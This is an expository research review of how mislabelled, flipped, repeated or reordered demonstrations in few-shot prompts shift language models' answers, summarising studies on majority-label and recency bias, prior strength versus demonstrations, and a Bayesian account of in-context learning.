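Mislabelling a demonstration usually also changes how often each label appears, and it can change which label comes last. For example, if four film reviews should be labelled negative, positive, negative, positive and the fourth is mislabelled, the prompt has three negatives and one positive, and its last label is "negative". A model might then answer "negative" because it learned a false rule about reviews, or only because that label was the most frequent or most recent. Label frequency and recency can mislead a model even when every label is correct.

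Researchers have to keep the label counts the same, and ideally the final label too, to measure the harm from false labels alone. They could do this by swapping the labels of the first two reviews. Yoo and colleagues shuffled the labels in their prompts, which kept the counts the same, and the false pairings still lowered GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews.

### Majority-label and recency bias

Zhao and colleagues studied frequency and order using only correctly labeled demonstrations. They gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews and tried them in every possible order. Changing only the order could raise accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%.

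Zhao and colleagues traced much of the instability in few-shot accuracy to two biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency toward the answer that appears most often in the prompt, and recency bias is a tendency toward the answer nearest the end. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model strongly preferred "negative". Even after three positive reviews followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative". On a balanced test set, this limits accuracy to about 60%, because the model can identify at most about a fifth of the positive reviews.

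One demonstration can be worse than none. On a dataset with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, and the model often just repeated that example's topic. The model also repeated answers from the prompt when completing facts such as "Obama was born in". Half of its answers matched one of the four in the prompt, when only a quarter should have. This excess was nearly twice as large for the last demonstration's answer as for the first's.

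Newer models seem less sensitive to order on average. *Order Matters* (2025) found that the average variation in scores was 0.020 when the same demonstrations were reordered and 0.023 when different ones were chosen. Both figures are small, though order mattered almost as much as choice. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was more sensitive to order than the other small models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that reordering twelve demonstrations left the average margin between answers unchanged, because some attention heads favour late demonstrations and others offset this preference. The margins on individual prompts could still have changed substantially.

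### Label words and existing preferences

Models favor some label words whatever the demonstrations contain. In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested two ordinary language models and three diffusion models, which write by repeatedly filling in masked text. All five had eight or nine billion parameters. The tests covered 20 pairs of label words, with equal numbers of each label. With "circle" and "square" as the labels, "circle" made up more than 80% of the answers in 170 of 172 conditions. "Strong" and "weak" worked well for all five models. In about three quarters of the cases where a model settled on one word, it already favored that word with no demonstrations.

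The order of the labels could also determine which one a model favored. Guo and Yuan used "cat" and "dog" as arbitrary labels for sentences that weren't about animals. One diffusion model answered "cat" at least 82% of the time when the labels alternated, and "dog" at least 83% of the time when they were arranged in pairs. On a balanced test set, both prompts give an accuracy near 50%, which looks like random guessing even though the model mostly repeats one label.

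A model's existing preference for one label can also make majority-label bias stronger in one direction than the other. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether another model's answers to questions about videos were acceptable. They kept the same 200 answers from each of two datasets and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

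| Verdicts in the judge's examples | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no (two sets) | 55.0%, 55.5% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Using three "yes" verdicts in a set of four examples raised the judge's acceptance rate far above the human rate, while using three "no" verdicts hardly changed the judge's rate. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward "yes", so the "no" examples first had to offset this bias. The evidence is thin because each skew was tested with only one set. The set with three "yes" verdicts also had a different mix of question types, and the order of the verdicts could have affected the results.

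### One label on every demonstration

Liu tested the extreme case of majority-label bias by putting the same label on all eight demonstrations. In the main task, the model reads a short description such as "barks, fetches sticks" and answers "dog" or "cat". Every demonstration had the label "cat", and Liu scored the model only on descriptions of dogs. The control prompts had equal numbers of both labels. All six models were base models.

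| Model | Accuracy, all labels "cat" | Accuracy, balanced labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0% | 53% ± 27 |
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 56% ± 35 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 51% ± 39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12% | 60% ± 25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1% | 70% ± 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86% ± 7 |

These scores cover only one class, so a model that always answers "cat" gets 0% here but would get 50% over both classes. Pythia-1B also scored 0% on cats when every label was "dog", so a general preference for the word "cat" doesn't explain the result. Doubling the number of demonstrations to 16 didn't help Pythia-1B.

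Several of the balanced scores are close to 50%, although three of the models scored 90% to 100% on this task with no demonstrations. The spreads are also very large. A model that answered "dog" to everything under some prompts and "cat" to everything under others would average about 50% with a spread of about 50 points, and Llama-3.2-1B is close to that. Its balanced prompts may often have led it to repeat one label, as Guo and Yuan describe. The size of the gap is therefore unreliable for the smaller models on this task. For Llama-3.2-1B, Liu reports a gap of 51 points in one comparison and 70 in another.

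The other tasks give firmer evidence. Liu tested sentiment, temperature (hot or cold) and size (big or small) on three of the models and found gaps of 84 to 100 points. A gap of 100 points means balanced demonstrations gave a perfect score and uniform ones gave zero. The controls clearly worked, although these tasks are very easy and had only ten test items per class.

A version with four possible answers (dog, cat, bird and fish) also avoids the problem of weak controls. Guessing would score 25%, and three models scored 78% to 92% with balanced demonstrations. When all eight demonstrations had the same wrong label, all three models scored 0% and assigned that label a probability of at least 83%. With random labels, they still scored 45% to 73%. Many random labels are wrong, but the prompt usually still contains several different answers, including the right one.

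Liu's experiments don't compare a one-sided prompt whose labels are all correct with an equally one-sided prompt that includes incorrect labels. They therefore show the effect of repeating a label, but can't show how much incorrect labels add to that effect.

### From seven matching labels to eight

Liu also varied how many of the eight demonstrations had the label "cat". Accuracy on dogs fell as the number rose. For Qwen3-8B, the sharpest drop was at the last step, from 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" to 0% with eight "cat" labels. Liu suggests this may be a threshold at which the model gives only one answer.

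The effect of position suggests a simpler explanation than a threshold in how the model weighs evidence. When Liu placed one corrective "dog" example last, just before the query, accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. Placing the same example first made no difference. If Qwen3-8B behaves like this and the position of the lone "dog" varied between prompts, a score of 42% could be an average of near-perfect and near-zero results. A model that was always right when "dog" came in one of the last three of the eight places, and always wrong otherwise, would score about 38%. With eight "cat" labels, there is no "dog" example, so the score would drop to zero.

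The corrective last example had the label that was right for every item Liu scored, so the result doesn't show that a good last example would repair every prompt. If the query had been about a cat, a final "dog" might have caused an error, as the final "negative" did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

These errors can occur even when each label appears equally often. Liu found that Pythia models with at least a billion parameters were 72 to 81 points less accurate when the labels strictly alternated than when the same labels were shuffled. The pattern "cat, dog, cat, dog" continues with "cat", even if the next description is of a dog.

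### Nonsense labels

Repeating the most common or most recent label would explain most of these results. To test whether this is the whole explanation, Liu labelled the demonstrations with five nonsense words (foo, bar, vex, nit and orb) that had no consistent link to the descriptions. No single word dominated the prompt, so there was no obvious one to copy. Four models still assigned the five words a combined 42% to 67% of the probability, roughly 8% to 13% each. The true answer, "dog", received less than 0.2%. When every demonstration was labelled "foo", that word received more than 92%.

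The models had learned which words appear in the answer position and spread their probability over all of them, which goes beyond copying one label. They may still have been copying in a looser sense, because a model that copied a little from each demonstration would also give each of the five words a moderate share.

Liu goes further and argues that models treat the labels in the prompt as a complete list of permitted answers, overriding the meaning of the query. Two of Liu's own results count against this. First, the correct animal got almost no probability even in the zero-shot test, so the nonsense labels could hardly lower it further. Second, in the four-answer task, Liu tried prompts that used "cat", "bird" and "fish" as labels but never "dog". Leaving a real label out of the prompt makes it less likely, but Llama-3.2-1B still gave "dog" 35% of the probability and Qwen3-8B gave it 41%.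 Pythia-1B gave it only 4%.

Models also copy the form of the labels. With two-word labels such as "very positive", the probability that an answer began with "very" rose from below 0.1% to between 74% and 98%, whichever sentiment the demonstrations showed. The next word depended on the demonstrations. When every label was "very negative", the probability of "positive" after "very" was only 5% to 17%. This helps explain why the same demonstrations can teach a model the right answer format, as Min and colleagues found, and still lead it to the wrong answer.

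### Chat formatting

Most people now use instruction-tuned models through a chat template, which adds markers showing where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Liu's results on whether the template helps are mixed. Without it, two instruction-tuned models behaved much like the base models, with gaps of 52 to 87 points between uniform and balanced labels. The template reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With the template, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favoured the right answer more with uniform labels than with balanced ones, and Liu has no firm explanation for this reversal. Results from two models are not enough to establish how much chat formatting protects the much larger systems in general use, and the base-model figures shouldn't be applied directly to those systems.

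### Following the labels of similar examples

*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence about correct but one-sided labels. The researchers tested ChatGPT, Llama 2, Mistral and a version of GPT-3, all instruction-tuned, on nine classification datasets with five demonstrations per prompt. For each query, they drew the demonstrations either only from the query's correct class or only from other classes, choosing them at random or retrieving the ones most similar to the query. Every demonstration kept its correct label.

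Demonstrations from the wrong classes lowered accuracy considerably, even though their labels were correct. Retrieved examples lowered it more than random ones did. Majority-label bias alone can't explain this difference, since both kinds of prompt left out the right label. Labels had more influence on the models' answers when their examples resembled the query.

Retrieval normally helps because the texts most similar to a query tend to share its label, so a model that copies their labels is usually right. Because of this copying, a wrong label does more harm on a close match than on an unrelated example, which fits the large losses in accuracy that Mishra and colleagues found when they mislabelled retrieved texts.

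Repeating a label affected some of these models less than Liu's results would suggest. Long and colleagues separated gains in choosing the right class from gains in using the permitted label words. When five random examples all had the label that was correct for the test input, ChatGPT and GPT-3 got worse at choosing the class than they were with a random mix of labels, while Mistral and Llama 2 got much better. If ChatGPT and GPT-3 had just repeated the majority label, they would have improved too. All four models also gave answers outside the permitted labels more often when every example had the same label.

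When Long and colleagues made every label wrong, the models got worse at choosing the class but kept nearly all the gains from using the permitted words. Those gains made up most of the benefit of demonstrations, so keeping them limited the fall in total accuracy. This helps explain the small average losses in the original random-label study.

### Correct demonstrations that lower accuracy

Even correct labels in a reasonable mix can lower accuracy if the inputs are misleading. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Chenghao Qiu and colleagues edited film reviews to change their sentiment, then updated the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", with the label "negative". They replaced some or all of 32 demonstrations with edited reviews and tested the models on unedited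 reviews. Every prompt included a written instruction to classify sentiment.

| Model | Zero-shot | Ordinary reviews | All reviews edited | All replaced by neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
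| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The last column shows results for demonstrations that were irrelevant statements, such as "The sun rises in the east". These did much less harm to the small models than correctly labeled reviews did. One likely reason is that in the reviews, "wonderful" appears next to the label "negative". A model that relies on individual words and misses the "can't" would be misled as it would by a flipped label.

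In each of the four newer model families, including Qwen3.5 from 2026, the largest model lost less than one point of accuracy. Llama-2-70B, the largest in the oldest family, fell from 100.0% to 87.6%. Llama-3.1-8B lost a third of its accuracy even with a written instruction and its own chat template, so neither reliably protects a small model.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the demonstrations and the queries. When they tested Llama-2-7B on edited reviews instead, edited demonstrations raised its accuracy from 48.0% to 88.7%, as this explanation predicts. But Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 15.8% in the same test, so matching the demonstrations to the queries doesn't always help.

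The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether the last examples matter most. With 24 of the 32 reviews edited, Llama-2-7B scored 77.5% when the edited ones came last and 81.1% when they came first. Llama-3.1-8B did better with them last, scoring 97.1%, compared with 83.4% when they came first.

Harder tasks gave similar results for small models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* also added irrelevant numbers to 16 worked maths problems without changing their solutions or answers. On the more complex problems, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while Llama-2-13B's stayed at about 56%.

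## Flipped labels against what the model already knows

Flipping every label in a prompt makes the demonstrations contradict what the model learned in training. For example, the model has learned that reviews calling a script dull are negative, but the prompt now labels such reviews "positive". If the prompt has equal numbers of each class, flipping leaves the label counts unchanged, so a preference for the most frequent label can't explain any change in accuracy.

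*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives a simple way to write this contest down. Its measure is the margin, which is the log probability of the label that fits the demonstrations minus that of the other label. With correct labels, the prior and the demonstrations favour the same answer. With flipped labels, they favour opposite ones:

```
margin with correct labels  =  R + P
margin with flipped labels  =  R − P
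```

R is the pull of the demonstrations and P is the pull of what the label words mean. If the demonstrations pull equally hard in both prompts, R is half the sum of the two margins and P is half their difference. With twelve demonstrations, the base model Qwen3-4B had margins of 5.40 and 0.35, so R was about 2.9 and P about 2.5. The model gave the right label roughly 220 times the probability of the wrong one when the demonstrations were labeled correctly, but gave the flipped label only 1.4 times the probability of the right one when the labels were flipped.

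Most studies instead report accuracy against the true labels. On a two-class task, a score below 50% then means that the demonstrations outweighed the model's prior knowledge on most items.

### The 2023 experiment

The best-known test of this kind is in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, by Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google. They used six two-class tasks: sentiment in film reviews, sentiment in financial news, subjective versus objective sentences, duplicate questions, textual entailment and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, newly drawn for each of the 100 test items in a dataset. The researchers flipped a growing share of the example labels, from none to all.

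When all the example labels were flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had followed the flipped labels on every item. Assuming it followed them on some items and answered the rest as before, it followed them on about 84% of items. The accuracy of PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters, fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, fell to about 50% at worst.

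Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the prior emerges with scale and that instruction tuning weakens it, but both conclusions need qualifying. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters but didn't follow flipped labels. The researchers dealt with this by counting every GPT-3 model as "small", which makes the claim about size partly circular. Instruction tuning doesn't always stop a model from following flipped labels, because text-davinci-002 followed them readily and belongs to OpenAI's instruction-tuned InstructGPT family. The evidence that tuning weakens the ability comes from PaLM and Flan-PaLM, where the researchers knew that the tuning was the only difference.

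The large drops are far too big to be sampling noise. With 100 items, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and an average over 600 items by about 4 points. A smaller problem is that some models, especially small ones, occasionally gave an answer that wasn't one of the two labels. These count as wrong, so they lower accuracy even though the model hasn't followed the flipped labels.

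The exception was classifying sentences as subjective or objective. Accuracy on this task dropped in every model family and at every size, so even small models followed the flipped labels to some extent. Wei and colleagues had no explanation for this, but a likely one is that people seldom write "subjective" or "objective" after a sentence, so training gives the model only a weak link between these words and the sentences they describe.

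### The "foo/bar" control

A model might fail to follow flipped labels because it can't learn the mapping from inputs to labels in the demonstrations, or because it learns the mapping but its prior is stronger. To separate these explanations, Wei and colleagues replaced the class names with "foo" and "bar" but kept the mapping intact, so a model could do well only by learning it.

Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when meaningless words replaced the labels, which suggests that small models were poor at learning the mapping from inputs to labels. On textual entailment with the labels "foo" and "bar", PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters but did well at 540 billion. A small model's failure to follow flipped labels on that task is therefore weak evidence about the strength of its prior.

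Medium-sized models behaved differently. On film reviews, text-curie-001 applied the "foo/bar" mapping 74 points better than the flipped one. It could clearly learn a mapping from the examples, but it didn't apply one that contradicted the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative".

The control also helps to explain the effect of instruction tuning. With "foo" and "bar", the smallest Flan-PaLM model beat the smallest PaLM model by 9.6 points, yet it was worse at following flipped labels. Tuning seems to have improved its learning of mappings while strengthening its prior even more. (A later fine-tuning method, described in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, restores the ability to follow flipped labels.)

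Meaningless labels don't perfectly isolate the effect of the demonstrations, though. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the margin for Qwen3-4B was 1.62 with invented labels, well below the effect of 2.9 that demonstrations had with real words. A model that does badly with "foo" and "bar" might still learn the same mapping with ordinary words as labels.

### Following the flip with less confidence

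Kossen and colleagues dispute both halves of the 2023 conclusion. They tested models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and scored them against the flipped labels, so accuracy above chance meant following the flip. Smaller models did change their predictions, and larger ones never fully overcame the prior. With more examples, performance on flipped labels rose above chance but then levelled off, and the models' predictions were much less certain than with correct labels.

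Entropy measures uncertainty here. It is zero when a model gives one label all the probability and highest when it treats every label as equally likely. The maximum is 0.69 with two classes, 1.10 with three and 1.39 with four. The table shows how much higher entropy was with flipped labels than with correct ones when the prompt held as many examples as would fit.

| Task | Classes | Examples | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-2 70B |
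|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 140 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Subjective or objective | 2 | 79 | −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Financial news | 3 | 73 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| News topics | 4 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Entropy can't be negative, so the 7B model's entropy on flipped film reviews must have been at least 0.52. That is about as uncertain as a 78% to 22% split, even after 140 examples that all followed the same rule. The larger 70B model had a much smaller gap on film reviews, which had two classes and many examples, but it had the largest gap of the three models on news topics, which had four classes and fewer examples.

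The small gaps for subjective and objective sentences fit Wei and colleagues' finding that this task is easy to flip. The gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because a model that is unsure even with correct labels will also show a small gap.

Kossen and colleagues also used the letters A and B as labels to check that the difficulty came from the labels' meanings. Models learned both possible assignments of the letters about equally fast, more slowly than the correct class names but faster than the flipped ones. This is what one would expect if the prior helps with the correct names, has no effect on the letters and interferes with the flipped names.

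### Telling the model about the flip

A person who saw flipped labels without warning might suspect a mistake, but could easily follow the rule once someone explained it. Kossen and colleagues tried explaining it to the model with three instructions placed before the examples. In one, they told the model that negative means positive and positive means negative. In another, they told it to ignore all prior knowledge, and in the third, to flip the meaning of all answers.

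The instructions helped most on film reviews with LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, and only when there were few examples. Performance sometimes dipped as the researchers added more examples, and the instructions made no difference in long prompts. Accuracy and confidence again levelled off below their levels with correct labels. The instructions had surprisingly little effect on LLaMA-2-70B, a newer model.

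These models were from 2023 and none had been trained on human feedback, so the result is weak evidence about whether current assistants can follow an announced flip. Kossen and colleagues expected that a more capable model might reverse all its answers when told to. Their result does show that the effects of stating a rule explicitly and giving many examples of it don't necessarily add together.

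### The claim that small models can't flip

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, by Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar, concludes that small models can't learn a flipped mapping from a few examples, which is the opposite of what Kossen and colleagues claim. It covers eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with one to eight demonstrations and a written instruction that names the task. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition.

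The rate is zero by definition. It counts the answers that match both the true label and the flipped label:

```
override rate  =  P( answer = true label  and  answer = flipped label )
```

For a negative review, the true label is NEG and the flipped label is POS. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero whether a model followed the flipped rule perfectly, ignored it, or guessed at random. The abstract describes the measure as correctness under the flipped meanings, which would be sensible to count, but the formula doesn't measure that.

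The paper reports "prompt alignment", the share of answers that match the flipped labels. With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 52.6% on one set of film reviews and 51.6% on another. With two classes, every answer that doesn't match the true label matches the flipped one, so these figures are 100% minus the accuracy.

The paper's appendix has full results. The table gives accuracy against the true labels on film reviews. The last column uses the same estimate as for text-davinci-002, which assumes that a model answers as it would with correct demonstrations whenever it doesn't follow the flipped labels.

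| Model | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped | Estimated share of answers following the flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% | 35% |
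| Gemma-3-1B | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% | 11% |

The base version of Llama-3.1-8B fell well below 50% accuracy with only eight demonstrations. The largest GPT-3 model, which has more than 20 times as many parameters, didn't fall below chance on average with 32 demonstrations. Size also doesn't predict which Gemma models are easier to flip, since the middle-sized model was the hardest.

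Accuracy was still falling quickly for most of these models when the experiment stopped. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about 21 points between four and eight demonstrations, and the base version lost 29. The data therefore show that eight demonstrations are often too few to make small models follow flipped labels, but not that small models are unable to do so.

On hate speech, flipped labels clearly affected even the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, which has one billion parameters. Its accuracy fell from 73.0% with eight correct demonstrations to 35.9% with eight flipped ones. By the same estimate, it followed the flipped labels on about 80% of posts. If the classes are uneven, label frequency could explain part of the fall in accuracy.

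### State-space and hybrid models

Models other than transformers also respond to flipped labels. Four of the seven small models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* use state-space layers, which compress everything read so far into a running summary of fixed size. Two of the four are hybrids that also have attention layers.

The researchers replaced each correct answer with one particular wrong option, in both the demonstrations and the test items. On 16 classification datasets, every model scored higher against these flipped labels with demonstrations than without. Scores rose with the number of demonstrations, and the models with attention layers improved the most.

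The paper presents this as evidence that all the models can learn unfamiliar associations from a prompt. That is fair, but beating the zero-shot score is an easy standard to meet in a flipped-label test. On a two-class task, a model that classifies 80% of items correctly with no demonstrations scores only 20% against the flipped labels. A rise to 40% counts as a gain of 20 points even though the prior still decides most answers. This could also explain why two models, Mamba2 and Zamba2, hardly gained from correct demonstrations but did gain from flipped ones, since their flipped scores may have started lower and had more room to rise.

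### From a few examples to many

Much of the disagreement about small models comes from differences in the number of examples. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct far longer prompts than the eight-example prompts that had left it near 50% on film reviews. The model had to sort financial news sentences into positive, neutral and negative, with the three labels rotated. They took this flipped-label task from 2024 work by Agarwal and colleagues on many-shot prompts, which contain dozens to hundreds of examples.

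With enough examples, the model began to give the rotated labels. The probability of the rotated label followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. A curve of this shape predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.96. A model that follows flipped labels after many examples will therefore appear to ignore them in an experiment that stops on the early, flat part of the curve.

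The same study also used prompts to make models answer as if they had an unpleasant personality, which their training discourages. Models needed substantially more examples to follow the flipped labels than to adopt this personality. This may be partly because the flipped-label task had three classes, but the difference also suggests that training strongly ties a word like "negative" to its ordinary meaning.

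Kossen and colleagues had judged from the plateaus in their results that more examples would not close the remaining gap, but they couldn't test this with prompts longer than their models' limits of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The S-shaped curve and the plateau in confidence are also compatible, because a model can choose the flipped label nearly every time but with less confidence than it would have in the correct one.

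### Prompts with only some labels flipped

Real collections of examples rarely have every label wrong, so the effect of flipping only some labels also matters. In a two-class task, flipping half of the labels at random is the same as using random labels, so an ideal learner would find no rule in the demonstrations and rely on its prior. It would keep its usual answers when fewer than half of the labels were flipped, and reverse them when clearly more than half were.

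Wei and colleagues found that as the share of flipped labels rose, small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat, while large models' accuracy fell far below 50%. Models that learn better from examples therefore lose more accuracy when most of the examples are wrong.

The position of the flipped examples matters as well as their share. Kossen and colleagues built prompts with correct labels followed by flipped ones, flipped labels followed by correct ones, or the two alternating. Each prompt ended up with equal numbers of both. On almost every task they tested, the models leaned toward whichever labeling rule came last, which shows that they didn't weigh all the examples equally.

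This differs from the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found, in which a model repeats the last label. Here the labels near the end were mixed, and the model favoured the most recent rule for assigning them. Mislabelled examples are likely to do more harm at the end of a prompt than at the beginning.

### What each paper counts as overriding

Much of the dispute between Wei and colleagues and Kossen and colleagues is about what counts as overriding a model's prior. In their 2023 Google paper, Wei and colleagues say that a model does so if its accuracy drops below 50%. Kossen and colleagues ask whether the model does as well with flipped labels as with correct ones, including in its confidence. The 22.5% score for text-davinci-002 easily meets the first standard but not the second, which would require 9.7%. Both descriptions of the model are accurate, but the first matters more to a user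 who wants to know whether false examples are dangerous.

The 50% threshold matters for small models as well. A fall in accuracy from 92% to 55% doesn't count as overriding in the Google paper, but it raises the error rate from 8% to 45%. Mislabelled examples are a serious problem long before accuracy falls to 50%.

### Differences between tasks

A low zero-shot score might seem to show a weak prior that flipped labels can easily defeat. The results in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* show that this is unreliable. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B had almost identical scores on two tasks until the labels were flipped:

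| Task | Zero-shot | 8 correct | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 40.5% | 75.2% | 34.6% |
| Duplicate questions | 40.3% | 77.3% | 60.1% |

On duplicate question detection, flipped demonstrations raised accuracy by about 20 points over zero-shot. The model could evidently already tell whether two questions matched, and even wrongly labelled examples showed it how to answer. On hate speech detection, the model followed the flipped labels over what it already knew.

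The difference may lie in how easily a model can learn each flipped rule. When the rule is hard to learn, the model keeps answering from its prior, even if that prior is weak. Hateful posts share words and tone, so a few examples make the flipped rule easy to see. Whether two questions match depends on comparing them, and the matching pairs in a prompt may have no topic or vocabulary in common. Entailment also depends on comparing two texts, and it was the task on which all but the largest PaLM model failed with "foo" and "bar".

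Flipped labels can be hard for models to follow on reasoning tasks for a similar reason. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested a task in which the model reads a series of movements and says whether they lead back to the starting point. When "yes" and "no" were swapped, prompting the model with examples did much worse than fine-tuning it on them. The model has to work out the true answer to each example before it can notice that the label is the opposite.

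Models also rely mainly on their prior when the examples are hard to interpret. In *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, Liu, Yu and He (2024) asked large models to write a rule that distinguishes two groups, such as funny and unfunny Reddit posts. GPT-4o's best rules had an average accuracy of 68.6% whether or not it had seen 30 labelled examples. Liu, Yu and He report that the prior was hard to override even when they flipped the labels. Correct examples had no measurable effect here, so flipped ones would not be expected to have much.

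### Three or more classes

When there are more classes, flipping is harder to learn, and a drop in accuracy is weaker evidence that a model has learned it. On a dataset with four news topics, eight flipped demonstrations cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 85.6% to 43.9%. Only 20.8% of its answers matched the flipped labels. The other two wrong topics made up 35.3%, an average of about 17.7% each, so the model chose the flipped label only slightly more often than it chose another wrong topic.

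Eight examples are very few for learning such a rule. If the topics are equally common and the examples are drawn at random, about 38% of prompts will lack at least one topic, and the model would have to guess that topic's new label from how the other labels changed. In a two-class task, eight examples nearly always include both classes, and the model can work out both new labels from either one.

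The results for three classes are mixed. On one entailment dataset, 27.0% of the same model's answers matched the flipped label and 14.1% were the other wrong label, so it had learned some of the rule. On another, the figures were 23.8% and 22.3%, nearly an even split. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* is right that these answers don't form a coherent flipped classifier, but its zero override rate can't show this.

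### Model size and instruction tuning within one family

Comparisons between model families make it hard to separate the effect of size from differences in training data and methods. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* avoids most of this problem by testing four sizes of the Qwen3 base model on the same prompts. Each prompt had six examples of each of two classes, and the prompts covered four easy distinctions, such as animals versus food and English versus Spanish.

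| Model | Margin, correct labels | Margin, flipped labels | Pull of the prior relative to the demonstrations (P/R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 0.73 |

These figures support a modest version of the 2023 claim about size. The prior gets stronger as models grow, but the effect of the demonstrations grows faster, so the balance shifts toward the flipped labels. This shift is gradual, with no sign of a sudden jump at any size. The flipped labels affected even the smallest model, where the demonstrations almost exactly offset the prior. Because the average margin was near zero, a test that only counts correct answers could easily make it look as if the labels had no effect.

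With flipped labels, the 8B model had a margin of 1.05, so it favoured the flipped label by a factor of about three. With correct labels, it favoured the right answer by a factor of more than 800. Kossen and colleagues found the same loss of confidence in older models.

Instruction tuning made both pulls about two and a half times stronger in Qwen3-4B. Their ratio rose only from 0.88 to 0.92, a slight shift toward the prior. Llama-3.1-8B shows a difference in the same direction on film reviews, with 37.4% for the base model and 47.4% for the tuned one. Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels therefore looks like a strong case of a common but often small effect. The size of the effect probably depends on how a developer tunes the model.

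## Examples as evidence about which task is meant

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, the influences of the demonstrations and the prior add up on a log scale. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, combines prior and evidence in the same way. This suggests treating demonstrations as evidence about which task the prompt's writer has in mind.

The best-known version of this idea comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They reasoned that because a training document, such as a biography, remains the same kind of text throughout, a model predicts its words better if it can infer what kind of document it is. A few-shot prompt requires the same skill. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because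 both earlier lines link a name to a nationality.

On this account, the model acts as if it inferred a hidden task from the demonstrations and then answered according to that task:

```
P( answer | prompt )  =  sum over tasks of  P( answer | task, prompt ) × P( task | prompt )

P( task | prompt )    is proportional to    P( prompt | task ) × P( task )
```

Each task contributes its own answer, weighted by how plausible the task is. A task gets more weight if it was common in the training text (P(task)) and if it makes the prompt probable (P(prompt | task)). The claim is only that the model answers as if it computed this weighted sum. It doesn't have to store a list of tasks or do the sum explicitly.

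P(prompt | task) depends on the whole text of the demonstrations, including the inputs. Five film reviews in a row are much more probable if the task is judging reviews than if it is answering science questions, whatever the labels are. The inputs can therefore identify the task even when the labels give no information. This is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding that randomly labelled demonstrations still help. Xie and colleagues also proved that longer examples reduce the error, because longer inputs contain more evidence.

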